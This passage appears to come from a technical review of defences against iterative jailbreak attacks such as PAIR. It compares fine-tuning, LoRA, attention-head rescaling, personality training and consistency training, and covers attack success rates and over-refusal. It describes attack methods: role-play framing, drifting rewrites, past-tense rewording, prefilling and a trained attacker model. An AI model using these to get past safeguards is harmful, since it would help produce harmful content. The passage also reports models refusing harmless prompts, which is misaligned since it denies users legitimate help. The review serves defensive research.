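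Vicuna and Mixtral both date from 2023. Much stronger open models are now available, and PAIR would probably do better against these targets with one of them than the published figures suggest. This matters when PAIR is also used to measure a defence. Suppose refusal training cuts PAIR's success on Llama-3-8B from 20% to 5% with Vicuna as the attacker. We would learn almost nothing about the roughly 46% of requests where a stronger attacker would have succeeded and Vicuna never did. The training may have taught the model to resist attacks on those requests too, or only on the ones where a successful attack was easy to find.

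### More rounds and drifting requests

In one test, giving PAIR more rounds to learn from the target's refusals did little to help a weak attacker. Sabbaghi and colleagues raised PAIR's limit from 3 rounds to 15 and used Mixtral to attack Llama-2-7B. Only two of PAIR's successes, 11% of the total, came after the third round.

Their own attack runs for the same number of rounds, and 37% of its successes came after the third. It gets a numerical measure of how close the target came to complying, while PAIR gets only a refusal and a score of zero. With this feedback, Vicuna as the attacker reached 64% on Llama-3-8B, about the same as PAIR with Mixtral. Extra rounds can therefore help, and even make up for a weak attacker, but only if the feedback shows which failed prompts were closer to success. The measure requires the target's token probabilities, which an outside attacker often can't see.

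Sabbaghi and colleagues also noticed that in later rounds, after a few refusals, PAIR's attacker model tends to move away from the original request until it finds something the target will answer. Coalson and Hong describe a similar pattern in PAIR's fictional scenarios, where the target writes a story or an invented news article that no longer answers the original request, though it may still contain something usable. Phrase matching counts every such reply as a success, but a judge that compares the reply with the original request counts many of them as failures. This is probably one reason PAIR drops so far in the ranking when the judge is stricter.

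Markasserithodi and colleagues report both refusal rates and average scores in *CHASE*, which allows a rough check. Refusals score zero, so dividing the average score by the share of replies that were not refusals gives the average score of those replies.

| Attack and requests | Refused | Average score | Average score without refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR, BeaverTails | 8% | 0.629 | 0.68 |
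| TAP, BeaverTails | 30% | 0.575 | 0.82 |
| PAIR, JailbreakBench | 11% | 0.705 | 0.79 |
| TAP, JailbreakBench | 41% | 0.501 | 0.85 |

PAIR's lead over TAP comes entirely from avoiding refusals. When the model did answer, TAP got more harmful replies on both sets. One natural explanation is that PAIR's prompts drifted from the original request, since TAP discards prompts that drift and PAIR does not. Alternatively, TAP may have succeeded on a smaller and easier group of requests, where any attack would have drawn a detailed reply.

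Chao and colleagues gave PAIR's attacker model three strategies, and 82 of the 88 jailbreaks it found on Vicuna came from role-playing. If most successful rewrites share one kind of framing, a small number of examples might be enough to teach a model to refuse them. But drift affects the training data as well as the test. Some of those rewrites will have become requests for harmless fiction, and pairing them with refusals would teach the model to refuse harmless fiction too. A team that collects PAIR prompts for training therefore needs to check that each one is still a harmful request, and not only that the target complied with it.

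## Fine-tuning on a few dozen examples

In November 2026, Obidov and colleagues trained five open models on 30 examples each and tested them on nine kinds of attack, including PAIR, which they had kept out of the training data. Ordinary supervised fine-tuning raised the average share of rejected attacks from 71% to 96%, but the trained models gave helpful answers to only 25% of harmless prompts.

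### The supervised baseline

In the *AttentionSwitch* study, Obidov and colleagues also trained each model on 120 examples, with the same half-and-half mix of harmful and harmless prompts. The test has 2,115 harmful prompts, divided equally among the attacks.

The fine-tuning has two versions. *Full fine-tuning* updates every weight in the model. *LoRA* (low-rank adaptation) keeps the original weights fixed and learns a small correction to some of them. It replaces a weight matrix W with W + BA, where the product BA has the same shape as W. Here B has 16 columns and A has 16 rows, so adapting a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix means learning about 131,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million.

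In the table, the number before each slash is for 30 examples and the number after it is for 120. All figures are percentages.

| Model | Training | Attacks rejected | Harmless prompts answered | Over-refusal | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Full | 99 / 97 | 4 / 10 | 99 / 94 | 24 / 24 |
| | LoRA | 79 / 83 | 81 / 93 | 22 / 5 | 23 / 24 |
| DeepSeek-7B | Full | 99 / 100 | 14 / 13 | 92 / 93 | 24 / 25 |
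| | LoRA | 99 / 99 | 79 / 90 | 14 / 5 | 44 / 29 |
| OpenChat-3.5-7B | Full | 85 / 100 | 0 / 11 | 100 / 96 | 24 / 24 |
| | LoRA | 100 / 61 | 1 / 3 | 95 / 97 | 24 / 25 |
| Vicuna-13B | Full | 99 / 99 | 8 / 24 | 99 / 90 | 24 / 24 |
| | LoRA | 100 / 100 | 81 / 22 | 9 / 80 | 50 / 27 |
| Gemma-3-27B | Full | 99 / 98 | 96 / 70 | 18 / 46 | 66 / 64 |
| | LoRA | 100 / 97 | 96 / 97 | 23 / 17 | 67 / 24 |
| Average | None | 71 | 99 | 9 | 58 |
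| | Full | 96 / 99 | 25 / 26 | 82 / 84 | 32 / 32 |
| | LoRA | 96 / 88 | 68 / 61 | 33 / 41 | 42 / 26 |

After full fine-tuning on 30 examples, four of the five models answered only 0.4% to 14% of harmless prompts, and their MMLU scores fell to about 24%, when guessing on this four-option exam gives 25%. Training on 120 examples barely helped. LoRA did less damage on average, but its results were erratic. With LoRA, Vicuna answered 81% of harmless prompts after 30 examples and 22% after 120.

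Gemma-3-27B was the exception, still answering 96.4% of harmless prompts after full fine-tuning on 30 examples. Its MMLU score fell only from 72% to 66%, though over-refusal rose from 3% to 18%. It is the largest model in the study, so size may have protected it, but it also differs from the others in age and original training. With 120 examples it did worse, answering 70% of harmless prompts and refusing 46% of the alarming-looking ones.

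After LoRA training on 120 examples, OpenChat rejected only 25% of plain harmful requests, down from 69% before training, and failed on 97% of the alarming-looking harmless prompts. Refusal alone can't explain this damage, because a model that refused everything would have rejected the harmful requests too. OpenChat was probably producing text that neither refused nor helped. The MMLU scores also suggest broken models. After full fine-tuning on 30 examples, Llama, DeepSeek and OpenChat all scored exactly 24.15%, which is what would happen if all three picked the same option on every question.

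### Possible causes of the collapse

The training settings are an obvious possible cause of the collapse. Full fine-tuning and LoRA both made eight passes through the data, with learning rates of 2 × 10⁻⁵ and 2 × 10⁻⁴ respectively. Obidov and colleagues do not give the batch size, the number of examples behind each update to the weights, so eight passes through 30 examples could mean anywhere from 8 to 240 updates. Trying a lower learning rate or fewer passes would be an easy way to test whether the collapse was avoidable, but they report no such results.

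They tuned settings on a separate validation set of 30 harmful and 30 harmless examples, but it is unclear how far this covered the fine-tuning baselines. Full fine-tuning answered only 4% of harmless prompts, so it was probably not tuned for both safety and usefulness. Including the validation set, a developer who followed the same procedure would need 90 labelled examples rather than 30.

Repetitive refusals in the training data are another possible cause. *Safety Offset Learning* (2026) describes control experiments in which models trained on refusals ended up refusing indiscriminately. One training set contained a single refusal text and another contained 154 different ones, while the comparison set had 1,000 different helpful answers. The experiments therefore couldn't separate the effect of learning to refuse from the effect of seeing the same few replies repeatedly. The paper proposes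 testing this by using more varied refusals or adding ordinary helpful answers. The *AttentionSwitch* training sets contained equal numbers of helpful answers and refusals, and four models still collapsed.

The type of harmless data matters too. In experiments with Llama 2, *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) found that training with harmless prompts from Alpaca, a general collection of instructions, left the model with strong over-refusal. Harmless prompts built from the harmless parts of the harmful training prompts worked much better. This could explain why the *AttentionSwitch* models refused alarming-looking prompts, but not why they failed on ordinary ones, because the 500 ordinary test prompts came from Alpaca and general harmless data should prevent failures on prompts like these.

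### Earlier studies with more harmless data

In *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs*, Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues (2023) used LoRA to train three models that had no previous safety training. The training data combined 20,000 ordinary instructions with between 100 and 2,000 harmful ones, most of them paired with refusals. Harmful replies began to fall with the first 100 safety examples, and 500 to 1,000 were enough for a large reduction. General ability hardly changed. On a reading comprehension test, for example, LLaMA-7B scored 77.2% with no safety examples and 77.1% with 2,000.

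However, the model trained on 2,000 safety examples over-refused, giving exaggeratedly cautious replies to more than half of 50 XSTest prompts, even though its training set had ten ordinary instructions for every harmful one. At 500 safety examples, the ratio of ordinary to harmful examples was 40 to one, versus one to one in the *AttentionSwitch* study. Ordinary instructions are plentiful, so 500 safety examples plus 20,000 harmless ones may cost a developer less than the total suggests.

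One experiment by Bianchi and colleagues is relevant to prompt rewriting, although they did not test jailbreaks. They trained some models on harmful requests phrased as questions and others on the same requests phrased as instructions. The models trained on questions complied more often with harmful instructions, so changing the grammatical form of a request made the training less effective.

Much more capable models had the same weakness. *Does Refusal Training in LLMs Generalize to the Past Tense?* (Andriushchenko and Flammarion, 2024) used a language model to turn harmful requests into questions about how people did such things in the past. With 20 tries per request, this raised the attack success rate (ASR) on GPT-4o from 1% to 88%. The attack is simpler than PAIR because it generates each rewording independently, without using the target's replies.

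They then trained GPT-3.5 Turbo to refuse these questions, using 394 past-tense rewordings of 50 requests, each paired with the same one-line refusal. They kept the number of refusals fixed and varied the number of ordinary conversations in the mix. The table gives the ASR on 50 other requests and the over-refusal rate on 100 borderline harmless ones. The conversation counts are calculated from the percentages.

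| Refusals as share of training data | Ordinary conversations | ASR | Over-refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| No extra training | – | 74% | 3% |
| 2% | about 19,300 | 24% | 6% |
| 5% | about 7,500 | 0% | 22% |
| 10% | about 3,500 | 2% | 32% |
| 30% | about 900 | 0% | 61% |

Training on the same 394 attack examples produced over-refusal rates from 6% to 61%, depending on the rest of the training data. Only the 2% mix kept over-refusal to 10% or less, and a quarter of the attacks still succeeded against the model trained on it. Andriushchenko and Flammarion expected more data to improve this trade-off.

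The zeros are also limited evidence of robustness. Zero successes on 50 requests can't rule out a true ASR of about 6%. The same rewriting model and instructions produced both the training and the test prompts, so the trained model only had to recognise one style of rewording applied to new requests, whereas PAIR's attacker can change style after a refusal.

In *ASGuard*, Park, Park and Kang (2025) repeated the 5% and 30% mixes on four open models. They measured over-refusal with OR-Bench-Hard, a set of harmless prompts chosen because safety-trained models often refuse them, so the rates start higher. Each cell gives the percentage before training, after training with the 5% mix, and after training with the 30% mix.

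| Model | Past-tense ASR | Over-refusal | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 42 / 21 / 3 | 29 / 51 / 80 | 68 / 68 / 68 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 51 / 47 / 0 | 13 / 39 / 99 | 74 / 74 / 74 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 38 / 0 / 0 | 71 / 89 / 95 | 72 / 43 / 65 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 28 / 21 / 8 | 44 / 58 / 92 | 61 / 59 / 58 |

The 5% mix, which stopped the attack on GPT-3.5, barely helped Qwen and tripled its over-refusal. Success on one model is therefore weak evidence of how many examples another will need. On three of the four models, MMLU stayed within about two points of its starting score. This kind of training seems to commonly cause heavy over-refusal, but not a fall to chance on MMLU. The MMLU collapse in *AttentionSwitch* is thus more likely due to its settings or its tiny amount of harmless data.

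Adding refusal examples can make a model reject more safe requests while barely reducing its compliance with harmful ones. In *Refuse without Refusal* (2026), a Llama-3.1-8B model trained on 256 bare refusals complied with 3% of AdvBench requests and answered 48% of safe XSTest prompts. With 2,048 bare refusals, it complied with 1% and answered 16%. The model answered more safe prompts when the training replies explained what was wrong with a request but left out the stock statement of refusal. With 256 to 1,024 of these examples, it answered 71% to 75% of the safe prompts and complied with 2% or 3% of the AdvBench requests. These were plain harmful requests, so the results may not hold for rewritten ones.

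### Rescaling attention heads

The *AttentionSwitch* method avoids the collapse by leaving the model's weights alone. A language model of this kind has many *attention heads*, small components that carry information from earlier tokens to later ones. At each token, a head computes a query vector, compares it with vectors for the tokens so far, and combines information from those that match best. AttentionSwitch multiplies the output of about 20% of the heads by a positive number α, calculated as

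α = exp(λ × tanh(q·w/√d + b)).

Here q is the head's normalised query vector, d is its length, and w and b are learned separately for each head. Since λ = log 5 and tanh lies between −1 and 1, α lies between 1/5 and 5. A head with α = 1 works as it did before. Because α depends on the query, it can weaken a head on a harmful prompt without changing it on a harmless one.

Training has three stages:

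1. The method learns w and b for every head, with all heads rescaled.
2. It gives each head a score and adds random noise to the scores so that different combinations get a try. It rescales only the top 20%, and improves the scores and the scaling together.
3. It fixes the 20% of heads with the highest scores and refines their scaling further.

The loss is the same as in supervised fine-tuning. The defence has on the order of 10,000 learned parameters, in models with billions of weights. It can change the balance between attention heads but has little capacity to overwrite knowledge stored in the weights. The rescaling applies only while the model processes the prompt, but it still affects the reply because the model uses its stored representation of the prompt for every token it generates.

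| Training examples | Attacks rejected | Harmless prompts answered | Over-refusal | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 71.2% | 99.1% | 8.6% | 57.7% |
| 30 | 96.6% | 97.7% | 10.1% | 57.7% |
| 60 | 98.7% | 97.2% | – | – |
| 120 | 99.1% | 96.8% | 13.0% | 57.7% |

Most of the improvement came from the first 30 examples, which cut the share of successful attacks from 29% to 3%. This is one of the few published results with three training sizes, though Obidov and colleagues give no over-refusal rate for the middle one. They repeated the 30-example training with three random seeds and got nearly the same averages each time. They report no such repeats for the fine-tuning baselines, whose results varied much more across settings.

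A model can lose abilities even when its weights are frozen. The same group's earlier defence, DDPO, also freezes the weights. *Dynamic Deep Prompt Optimization for Defending Against Jailbreak Attacks on LLMs* (Obidov, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes a small neural network that takes the model's internal state at one layer and produces a single vector, which DDPO inserts into the sequence at that layer to steer the reply. Trained on 30 examples in the later study, DDPO rejected 96% of attacks and answered 91% of harmless prompts on average. But Llama-3.1-8B's MMLU score fell from 53% to 43%, and to 34% with 120 examples.

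Adapting the scaling to each prompt seems to be the most important part of AttentionSwitch. When Obidov and colleagues replaced the query-dependent scaling with a fixed multiplier for each head, average rejection after 30 examples fell from 97% to 83%. Choosing the heads first and learning the scaling afterwards reduced it only to 93%. Rescaling every head gave 92%, and rescaling 1% of them gave 78%.

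### Stored and live PAIR attacks

These averages overstate how well the defence works against PAIR, because six of the nine attacks use gradients to search for token strings, and AttentionSwitch is better at rejecting those. The table shows the share of PAIR attempts each model rejected after training on 30 examples. "Mixed" means the harmful examples included jailbreaks, and "plain" means all 15 were plain requests.

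| Model | Untrained | Full fine-tuning, mixed, static | LoRA, mixed, static | AttentionSwitch, mixed, static | AttentionSwitch, plain, static | AttentionSwitch, plain, live |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 71% | 100% | 93% | 99% | 98% | 78% |
| DeepSeek-7B | 38% | at least 99% | 100% | 81% | 85% | 72% |
| OpenChat-3.5-7B | 30% | 93% | 100% | 82% | 89% | 75% |
| Vicuna-13B | 47% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 99% | 92% |
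| Gemma-3-27B | 58% | 98% | 100% | 99% | 97% | 89% |
| Average | 49% | 98% | 99% | 92% | 94% | 82% |

Training on 15 plain harmful requests and 15 harmless ones raised the average rejection rate on stored prompts from 49% to 94%. The training included no rewrites of any kind, so the models must already have been able to recognise much of the harm. The training seems mainly to have made them act on that recognition more often. Quadrupling the number of mixed examples raised AttentionSwitch's static average from 92% to 98%, with DeepSeek improving from 81% to 98% and OpenChat from 82% to 92%.

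The live attack removed a good part of the gain, raising the average share of PAIR attempts that got through from 6% to 18%. AttentionSwitch's average rejection rate of 82% is still a large improvement on 49%, and it is higher than the rates for DDPO (74%) and ASGuard's fixed head scaling (55%).

Llama-3.1-8B improved much less than the other four models against a live attacker. Training cut the share of PAIR attempts that got through from 29% to 2% on stored prompts, but only to 22% against a live attacker. This 7-point drop could be chance, since the 29% and 22% figures each have a standard error of nearly 3 points. For the other four models, the share fell by 31 to 45 points. Llama had the lowest share before training, so the attacks that still worked on it may have been the hardest to recognise.

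PAIR's prompts tend to drift, so some of those attempts may also have ended as harmless requests that the model was right to answer. Obidov and colleagues do not say how many streams or rounds of PAIR they ran. A larger budget or a stronger attacker model would probably lower the live rejection rates.

The study did not run live PAIR against either version of fine-tuning. This hardly matters for the ruined models, because a model that can't answer ordinary prompts is unlikely to help an attacker. But the fully fine-tuned Gemma rejected 98% of stored PAIR prompts and remained usable. LoRA training on 30 examples gave Vicuna a perfect score on those prompts, left its MMLU score unchanged and slightly reduced over-refusal, although the model no longer gave a helpful answer to 19% of ordinary prompts. Running live PAIR against either of these two models would have been a fair test of whether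 plain fine-tuning on a few dozen examples can stop an attacker who adapts, so the study leaves that question open.

### Training on personality statements

Another approach uses a few dozen examples that contain no harmful requests. *Latent Personality Alignment* (Le, Williams-King and colleagues, 2026) trained models on 66 short statements like those in personality questionnaires. The models learn to agree with 45 that describe good traits, such as cooperation and rule-following, and to disagree with 21 that describe bad ones, such as malice.

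The training method is *latent adversarial training*. Before each round of updates, an algorithm searches for a small change δ to the model's internal activations that makes the wrong answer more likely. Training then adjusts the weights so that the model gives the right answer anyway. If f(x) stands for the activations on statement x, y for the right answer and θ for the weights, the aim is

min over θ of max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(f(x) + δ, y),

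where ε limits the size of the change. The hope is that a model which holds on to good traits under this pressure will also hold on to them when somebody tries to jailbreak it.

When Le and colleagues tested PAIR, training reduced its success rate from 25% to 3% on Llama-3-8B, but only from 15% to 11% on Llama-2-7B. MMLU scores stayed within two points on both. However, the trained model refused 97.3% of the harmless prompts in OR-Bench-Hard, compared with 99.6% for a model given standard latent adversarial training on thousands of harmful prompts. Le and colleagues present this as better calibration, but a model that refuses 97% of harmless requests with alarming wording barely distinguishes them from harmful ones. The low success rate on Llama 3 is therefore weak evidence of sample efficiency.

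*Efficient Safety Alignment of Language Models via Latent Personality Traits* (Merzouk, Smyth and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by an overlapping team, reports a smaller increase in over-refusal. The training again used 66 statements, but only undesirable ones that the model should disagree with. On Qwen3-8B, PAIR's success fell to nearly zero while refusals on OR-Bench-Hard rose from 53% to 66%. Standard latent adversarial training raised them to 99%. On Mistral-7B, which started with much weaker safety training, PAIR's success fell from 73% to 25%.

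Oddly, plain harmful requests still succeeded against Mistral 33% of the time after training, more often than PAIR or any of the other jailbreaks. The model may have learned to refuse based on the unusual style of jailbreak prompts more than on harm itself. Merzouk and colleagues don't report an over-refusal rate for Mistral, which would help to check this. They also describe only GCG and another gradient-based attack as adaptive, so the PAIR results are best treated as static.

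The importance of the personality content is also uncertain. When Le and colleagues reversed the answers, so that the model learned to agree with bad traits, most attacks succeeded more often than on the untrained model. But Merzouk and colleagues found that reversed, shuffled and irrelevant statements could all eventually make plain harmful requests succeed less often, though the model lost much more ability than with the right statements. In their experiments, using the right statements seems to have mattered more for preserving the model's usefulness than for producing refusals.

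The training instructions also contained one sentence that allowed the model to decline, with a sample refusal. When Merzouk and colleagues removed it, plain harmful requests still succeeded only 4% of the time, so the sentence can't explain the whole effect. They do not report a PAIR result for that version.

Neither study needed harmful prompts for training, but Le and colleagues used attacks to choose their final model. They trained many versions with different data and settings, then picked the one with the lowest attack success among those that lost no more than 2% on MMLU. A developer who repeated that search would need a collection of harmful prompts and attacks, which are not included in the count of 66 examples.

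## Fine-tuning on iteratively rewritten prompts

In *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation*, Han, Fujimoto and colleagues (2026) trained three open models on one PAIR rewrite of each of 100 harmful requests. They reported that the models then refused nearly all rewrites of other requests, even when the attacker trained against the defended model. However, one model lost about 20 points on science and mathematics tests, and the researchers did not measure how often any of the models refused harmless prompts that look harmful.

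### Consistency training

The method is a form of *consistency training*, which trains a model to answer a rewritten request as it answers the plain one. In the simplest version, a developer sends the model the plain harmful request, stores its refusal, and fine-tunes the model to give that refusal in reply to the rewrite. The loss is the usual supervised fine-tuning loss, L(x̃, y), where x̃ is the rewrite and y is the model's reply to the plain request x.

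*Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (Irpan, Turner and colleagues, 2025) gives two reasons for training a model on its own replies. Stored refusals go out of date when the company changes its rules, while replies newly generated by the current model follow whatever rules it has learned. Training on replies from an older model may also make a newer one less capable.

If a model complies with a plain request, consistency training will teach it to comply with the rewrites too. Irpan and colleagues therefore kept only pairs where the model being trained refused the plain request but complied with the jailbreak.

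### Results on Gemini and Gemma

Irpan and colleagues took harmful requests from HarmBench and made several jailbreaks from each one. They set the request in a role-play, added text before or after it, or hid it in a long list of harmless requests. None of these jailbreaks came from PAIR. After filtering, they had between 830 and 1,330 pairs of a request and its jailbreak, depending on the model, and trained each model for one pass over its pairs. There were fewer distinct requests than pairs, because one request could supply several.

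The table gives the results for Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash in percent. The jailbreaks come from ClearHarm and WildguardTest, and the harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones come from XSTest and WildJailbreak.

| Training | ClearHarm ASR | WildguardTest ASR | XSTest answered | WildJailbreak answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.8 | 47.2 | 89.5 | 98.1 |
| Own refusals | 2.9 | 8.4 | 77.9 | 73.1 |
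| Refusals from an older model | 11.2 | 13.9 | 82.6 | 87.5 |
| Preference pairs | 3.5 | 8.1 | 83.7 | 63.8 |
| Activation matching | 52.2 | 24.0 | 81.4 | 95.2 |

Training on the model's own refusals cut the ASR on ClearHarm from 67.8% to 2.9%, but the model then refused about a quarter of the harmless WildJailbreak prompts. Irpan and colleagues expected that adding harmless examples to the training set would reduce over-refusal, but they left them out to compare the methods in isolation. The 2.9% also depends on the training settings, which they chose for each model by a score that combines safety and helpfulness. Other settings gave smaller safety gains with less over-refusal.

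The over-refusal rates are less certain than the ASRs. They come from 86 XSTest and 105 WildJailbreak prompts, while the ASRs come from more than 3,000 jailbreak prompts. When the researchers checked the judge by hand on cases likely to be borderline, they agreed with 91% of its decisions about harmful replies but only 79% of those about refusals.

*Activation matching* uses no replies at all. It trains the model so that its internal activations on the jailbreak resemble the original model's activations on the plain request. The loss is the average of

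‖h(x̃) − h₀(x)‖²

over all layers and over the tokens that both prompts share at the end, where h₀ stands for the original model's activations. Averaged over the two tests of each kind, this gave an ASR of 38.1% and answered 88.3% of harmless prompts. Training on refusals gave 5.7% and 75.5%. The untrained model's averages were 57.5% and 93.8%, so activation matching bought less safety at a lower price.

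This method is also poorly suited to PAIR. Han and colleagues point out that it needs the two prompts to share some wording, but a PAIR rewrite may share none with the original request. Training on refusals does not require shared wording.

The evidence for training a model on its own refusals rather than an older model's is mixed. On Gemini, more jailbreaks succeeded after training on the older model's refusals, but there was less over-refusal. On Gemma 3 4B, a small open model, the pattern reversed. The older model's refusals cut the ClearHarm ASR from 88.8% to 3.9%, while Gemma's own refusals cut it only to 33.7% but preserved more helpful answers. On the three models tested, MMLU scores were 0.5 to 1.6 points higher with the model's own refusals. This small benefit for ability is not evidence that a model needs fewer examples to learn from its own refusals.

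### On-policy training

Han and colleagues trained on PAIR rewrites, as Markasserithodi and colleagues did for a control model in *CHASE*. They divided 200 HarmBench requests into 100 for training and 100 for testing, and paired each with one rewrite from a public collection. When a stored rewrite did not work on the models in the study, an attacker model wrote new ones, until more than 90% of the training requests had a rewrite that succeeded against the untrained model. Here n is 100 whether we count requests or rewrites.

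They compared two ways of learning from these pairs. *Fixed-target training* is the method already described, in which the model learns to reproduce a stored refusal. In *on-policy training*, the model learns from replies that it writes itself during training. The model under training, called the *student*, reads the rewrite and writes a reply. The *teacher*, a frozen copy of the original model, reads the plain request followed by the student's reply, and computes how likely it would have been to write each token. For the token yₜ, the difference is

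δₜ = log p_student(yₜ | x̃, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁) − log p_teacher(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁).

If δ is positive, the student was more likely than the teacher to write this token, and training makes the token less likely. The average of δ over the tokens the student might write is the *reverse KL divergence*, which is zero only when the two models assign the same probabilities.

This example uses invented probabilities for the first token of the student's reply and groups all tokens other than "Sure" and "Sorry" into one category.

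| First token | Student, given the rewrite | Teacher, given the plain request | δ |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Sure" | 0.70 | 0.02 | 3.56 |
| "Sorry" | 0.20 | 0.90 | −1.50 |
| Anything else | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.22 |

The divergence is 0.70 × 3.56 + 0.20 × (−1.50) + 0.10 × 0.22 = 2.21, and most of it comes from "Sure". If training changes the student's probabilities to 0.05, 0.87 and 0.08, the divergence falls to 0.02.

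The same calculation applies at every later token. If the student has already begun to comply, the teacher also receives that opening as input, and its probabilities indicate how the reply should continue. Fixed-target training never covers this situation because every stored reply is a refusal from the first word.

### Stored rewrites and a trained attacker

Han and colleagues tested both methods on the stored rewrites of the 100 test requests, then with an attacker trained against each model. The table gives the ASR in percent. The figures for the trained attacker come from the appendix.

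| Model | Test | Untrained | Fixed-target | On-policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | Stored rewrites | 32 | 0 | 0 |
| | Trained attacker | 95 | 17 | 0 |
| Qwen3-8B | Stored rewrites | 38 | 4 | 0 |
| | Trained attacker | 100 | 12 | 1 |
| gpt-oss-20b | Stored rewrites | 36 | 0 | 1 |
| | Trained attacker | 94 | 0 | 0 |

The static test has only about 100 requests, so it barely separates the methods. A reply counted as a successful jailbreak only if it scored at least 0.75 on StrongREJECT, which is a strict threshold.

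The trained attacker, a small open model called Qwen2.5-7B, revises prompts much as PAIR does. It writes a prompt, reads the target's reply and the reply's score, and revises the prompt up to four times. The main difference is that this attacker is trained by reinforcement learning to write prompts that work on a particular target, while PAIR's attacker model never changes. Han and colleagues trained a separate attacker against each target model on 15 of the test requests, then tested it on 83 others. The attacker could therefore apply what it learned on some requests to others, whereas PAIR starts afresh with each request.

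This attacker also had more information than PAIR's. It received a score between 0 and 1 for each failed attempt, and three examples of jailbreaks written for other requests. But its budget was smaller: eight sessions of five rounds, or at most 40 replies per request, compared with PAIR's usual 90.

The attacker could be very effective, succeeding 94% to 100% of the time against the untrained models. Its failures against the on-policy models are harder to interpret. It learned from differences in score between eight sessions on the same request, so it had nothing to learn from when the target refused in all eight. It may therefore never have become much better than an untrained attacker against a model that refused almost everything. A fairer test might train it on a weaker model first and then continue against the defended one.

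### Conflicting figures for fixed-target training

Han and colleagues report incompatible results for fixed-target training under this attack. The abstract gives an average defence rate of 87%, but according to the introduction, the attacker breaks 87% of test requests. The results section gives an average attack success rate of 5%, with about 12% on Qwen3-4B and 4% on Qwen3-8B.

The appendix lists ASRs of 16.9%, 12.0% and 0% for the three models. Their average is 9.6%, a defence rate of about 90%, which matches none of the other versions exactly. The caption to the main figure describes fixed-target training as leaving "more vulnerability on the Qwen3 models". That description is consistent with the appendix and the results section, but not with an attacker that succeeds on 87% of requests.

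The introduction most likely reports a defence rate as an attack rate. The results section may have mixed two tests, because the appendix gives 12% for Qwen3-8B under the trained attacker and 4% for the same model on stored rewrites. The appendix figures are the best to use because they include the number of requests and a confidence interval for each rate. In the appendix, the attacker succeeded on 14 of 83 requests against the fixed-target Qwen3-4B and on none against the on-policy version. For Qwen3-8B, it succeeded on ten against the fixed-target version and one against the on-policy version. These gaps are too large to attribute to chance in the choice of requests.

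### Lost abilities

On gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, both methods reached an ASR of 0%, but fixed-target training severely damaged the model's general capabilities. The table covers GPQA (hard multiple-choice science questions), MATH-500 (mathematics problems) and IFEval (following explicit instructions, such as a required format). Each cell gives three percentage scores, in order: before training, after fixed-target training and after on-policy training.

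| Model | GPQA | MATH-500 | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 41 / 39 / 43 | 89 / 88 / 89 | 84 / 45 / 68 |
| Qwen3-8B | 57 / 17 / 38 | 81 / 57 / 59 | 84 / 77 / 76 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 63 / 4 / 58 | 91 / 7 / 88 | 74 / 10 / 62 |

The fixed-target gpt-oss-20b scored 4% on GPQA, where guessing among the four options would give 25%. This means it usually failed to give any answer, so its perfect record against the attacker is weak evidence that it resists jailbreaks.

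On-policy training did much less damage to gpt-oss-20b, but not all the results fit the paper's title, which calls the degradation "minimal". Qwen3-8B lost 19 points on GPQA and 22 on MATH-500, and Qwen3-4B lost 16 on IFEval. Qwen3-8B did about as badly on MATH-500 with on-policy training as with fixed-target training.

The training settings could explain much of the difference between the methods. Fixed-target training used a learning rate ten times higher than on-policy training. On gpt-oss-20b, it made nine passes through the 100 examples in batches of eight, or about 115 updates, while on-policy training made five passes in batches of 32, or roughly 20 updates. Fixed-target training with a lower learning rate or fewer updates might not have damaged the model, and its ASR could then have been compared fairly with that of on-policy training.

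### A matched comparison

In *Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation*, Fu, Yu and colleagues (2026) compared the two kinds of training under more equal conditions. They trained five reasoning models with each method, using the same source of prompts, learning rate, batch size and number of passes. The prompts were not PAIR rewrites. The teacher received the same prompt as the student, plus an instruction that encouraged it to refuse harmful requests or answer harmless ones helpfully.

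They then ran PAIR on 159 HarmBench requests. The table gives the percentage of requests on which at least one attempt succeeded.

| Model | Untrained | Fixed-target | On-policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 62.9 | 39.0 | 45.9 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 52.8 | 31.4 | 25.2 |
| Qwen3-8B | 39.0 | 13.8 | 15.7 |
| R1-Distill-1.5B | 67.3 | 53.5 | 43.4 |
| R1-Distill-8B | 57.2 | 26.4 | 32.1 |
| Average | 55.8 | 32.8 | 32.5 |

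On-policy training did worse than fixed-target training on three of the five models, though the averages were almost identical. It preserved reasoning better, by three points on average. It was also clearly better against *prefilling*, an attack that forces the model to start its reply with compliant text. Prefilling succeeded on at most 7.5% of requests to the on-policy models and up to 26.4% of requests to the fixed-target ones.

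The difference between PAIR and prefilling makes sense because on-policy training gives feedback on replies that have started badly, which is the situation prefilling creates. PAIR controls only the prompt. It can make a compliant opening more likely, but a model that recognises the request and refuses from the first word doesn't need to recover from a bad start.

These results count against a general rule that on-policy training protects better against iterative attacks, and they make it more likely that unequal settings produced part of the gap in the earlier comparison. They do not directly contradict the results of Han and colleagues, because the training prompts were different, and on-policy training may help more when the student is trained on rewrites that jailbreak it.

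### Why fixed refusals leave gaps

*Adversarial Self-Distillation* (Akhondzadeh, Zargarbashi and Bojchevski, 2026) explains theoretically why fixed refusals are weak training targets. The fixed-target loss depends only on the model's probabilities for the tokens in the stored refusal. Suppose two models give that refusal the same probability, but after a compliant opening, one always switches to refusing and the other always continues to comply. Their loss is identical, so training doesn't favor the safer one.

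The proof assumes that a model's behaviour after one opening can change independently of its behaviour after another. Real networks use the same weights for both, so learning to refuse from the start may also improve recovery. The proof therefore shows only which behaviour the loss leaves undetermined, and can't be used to predict what a trained model will do.

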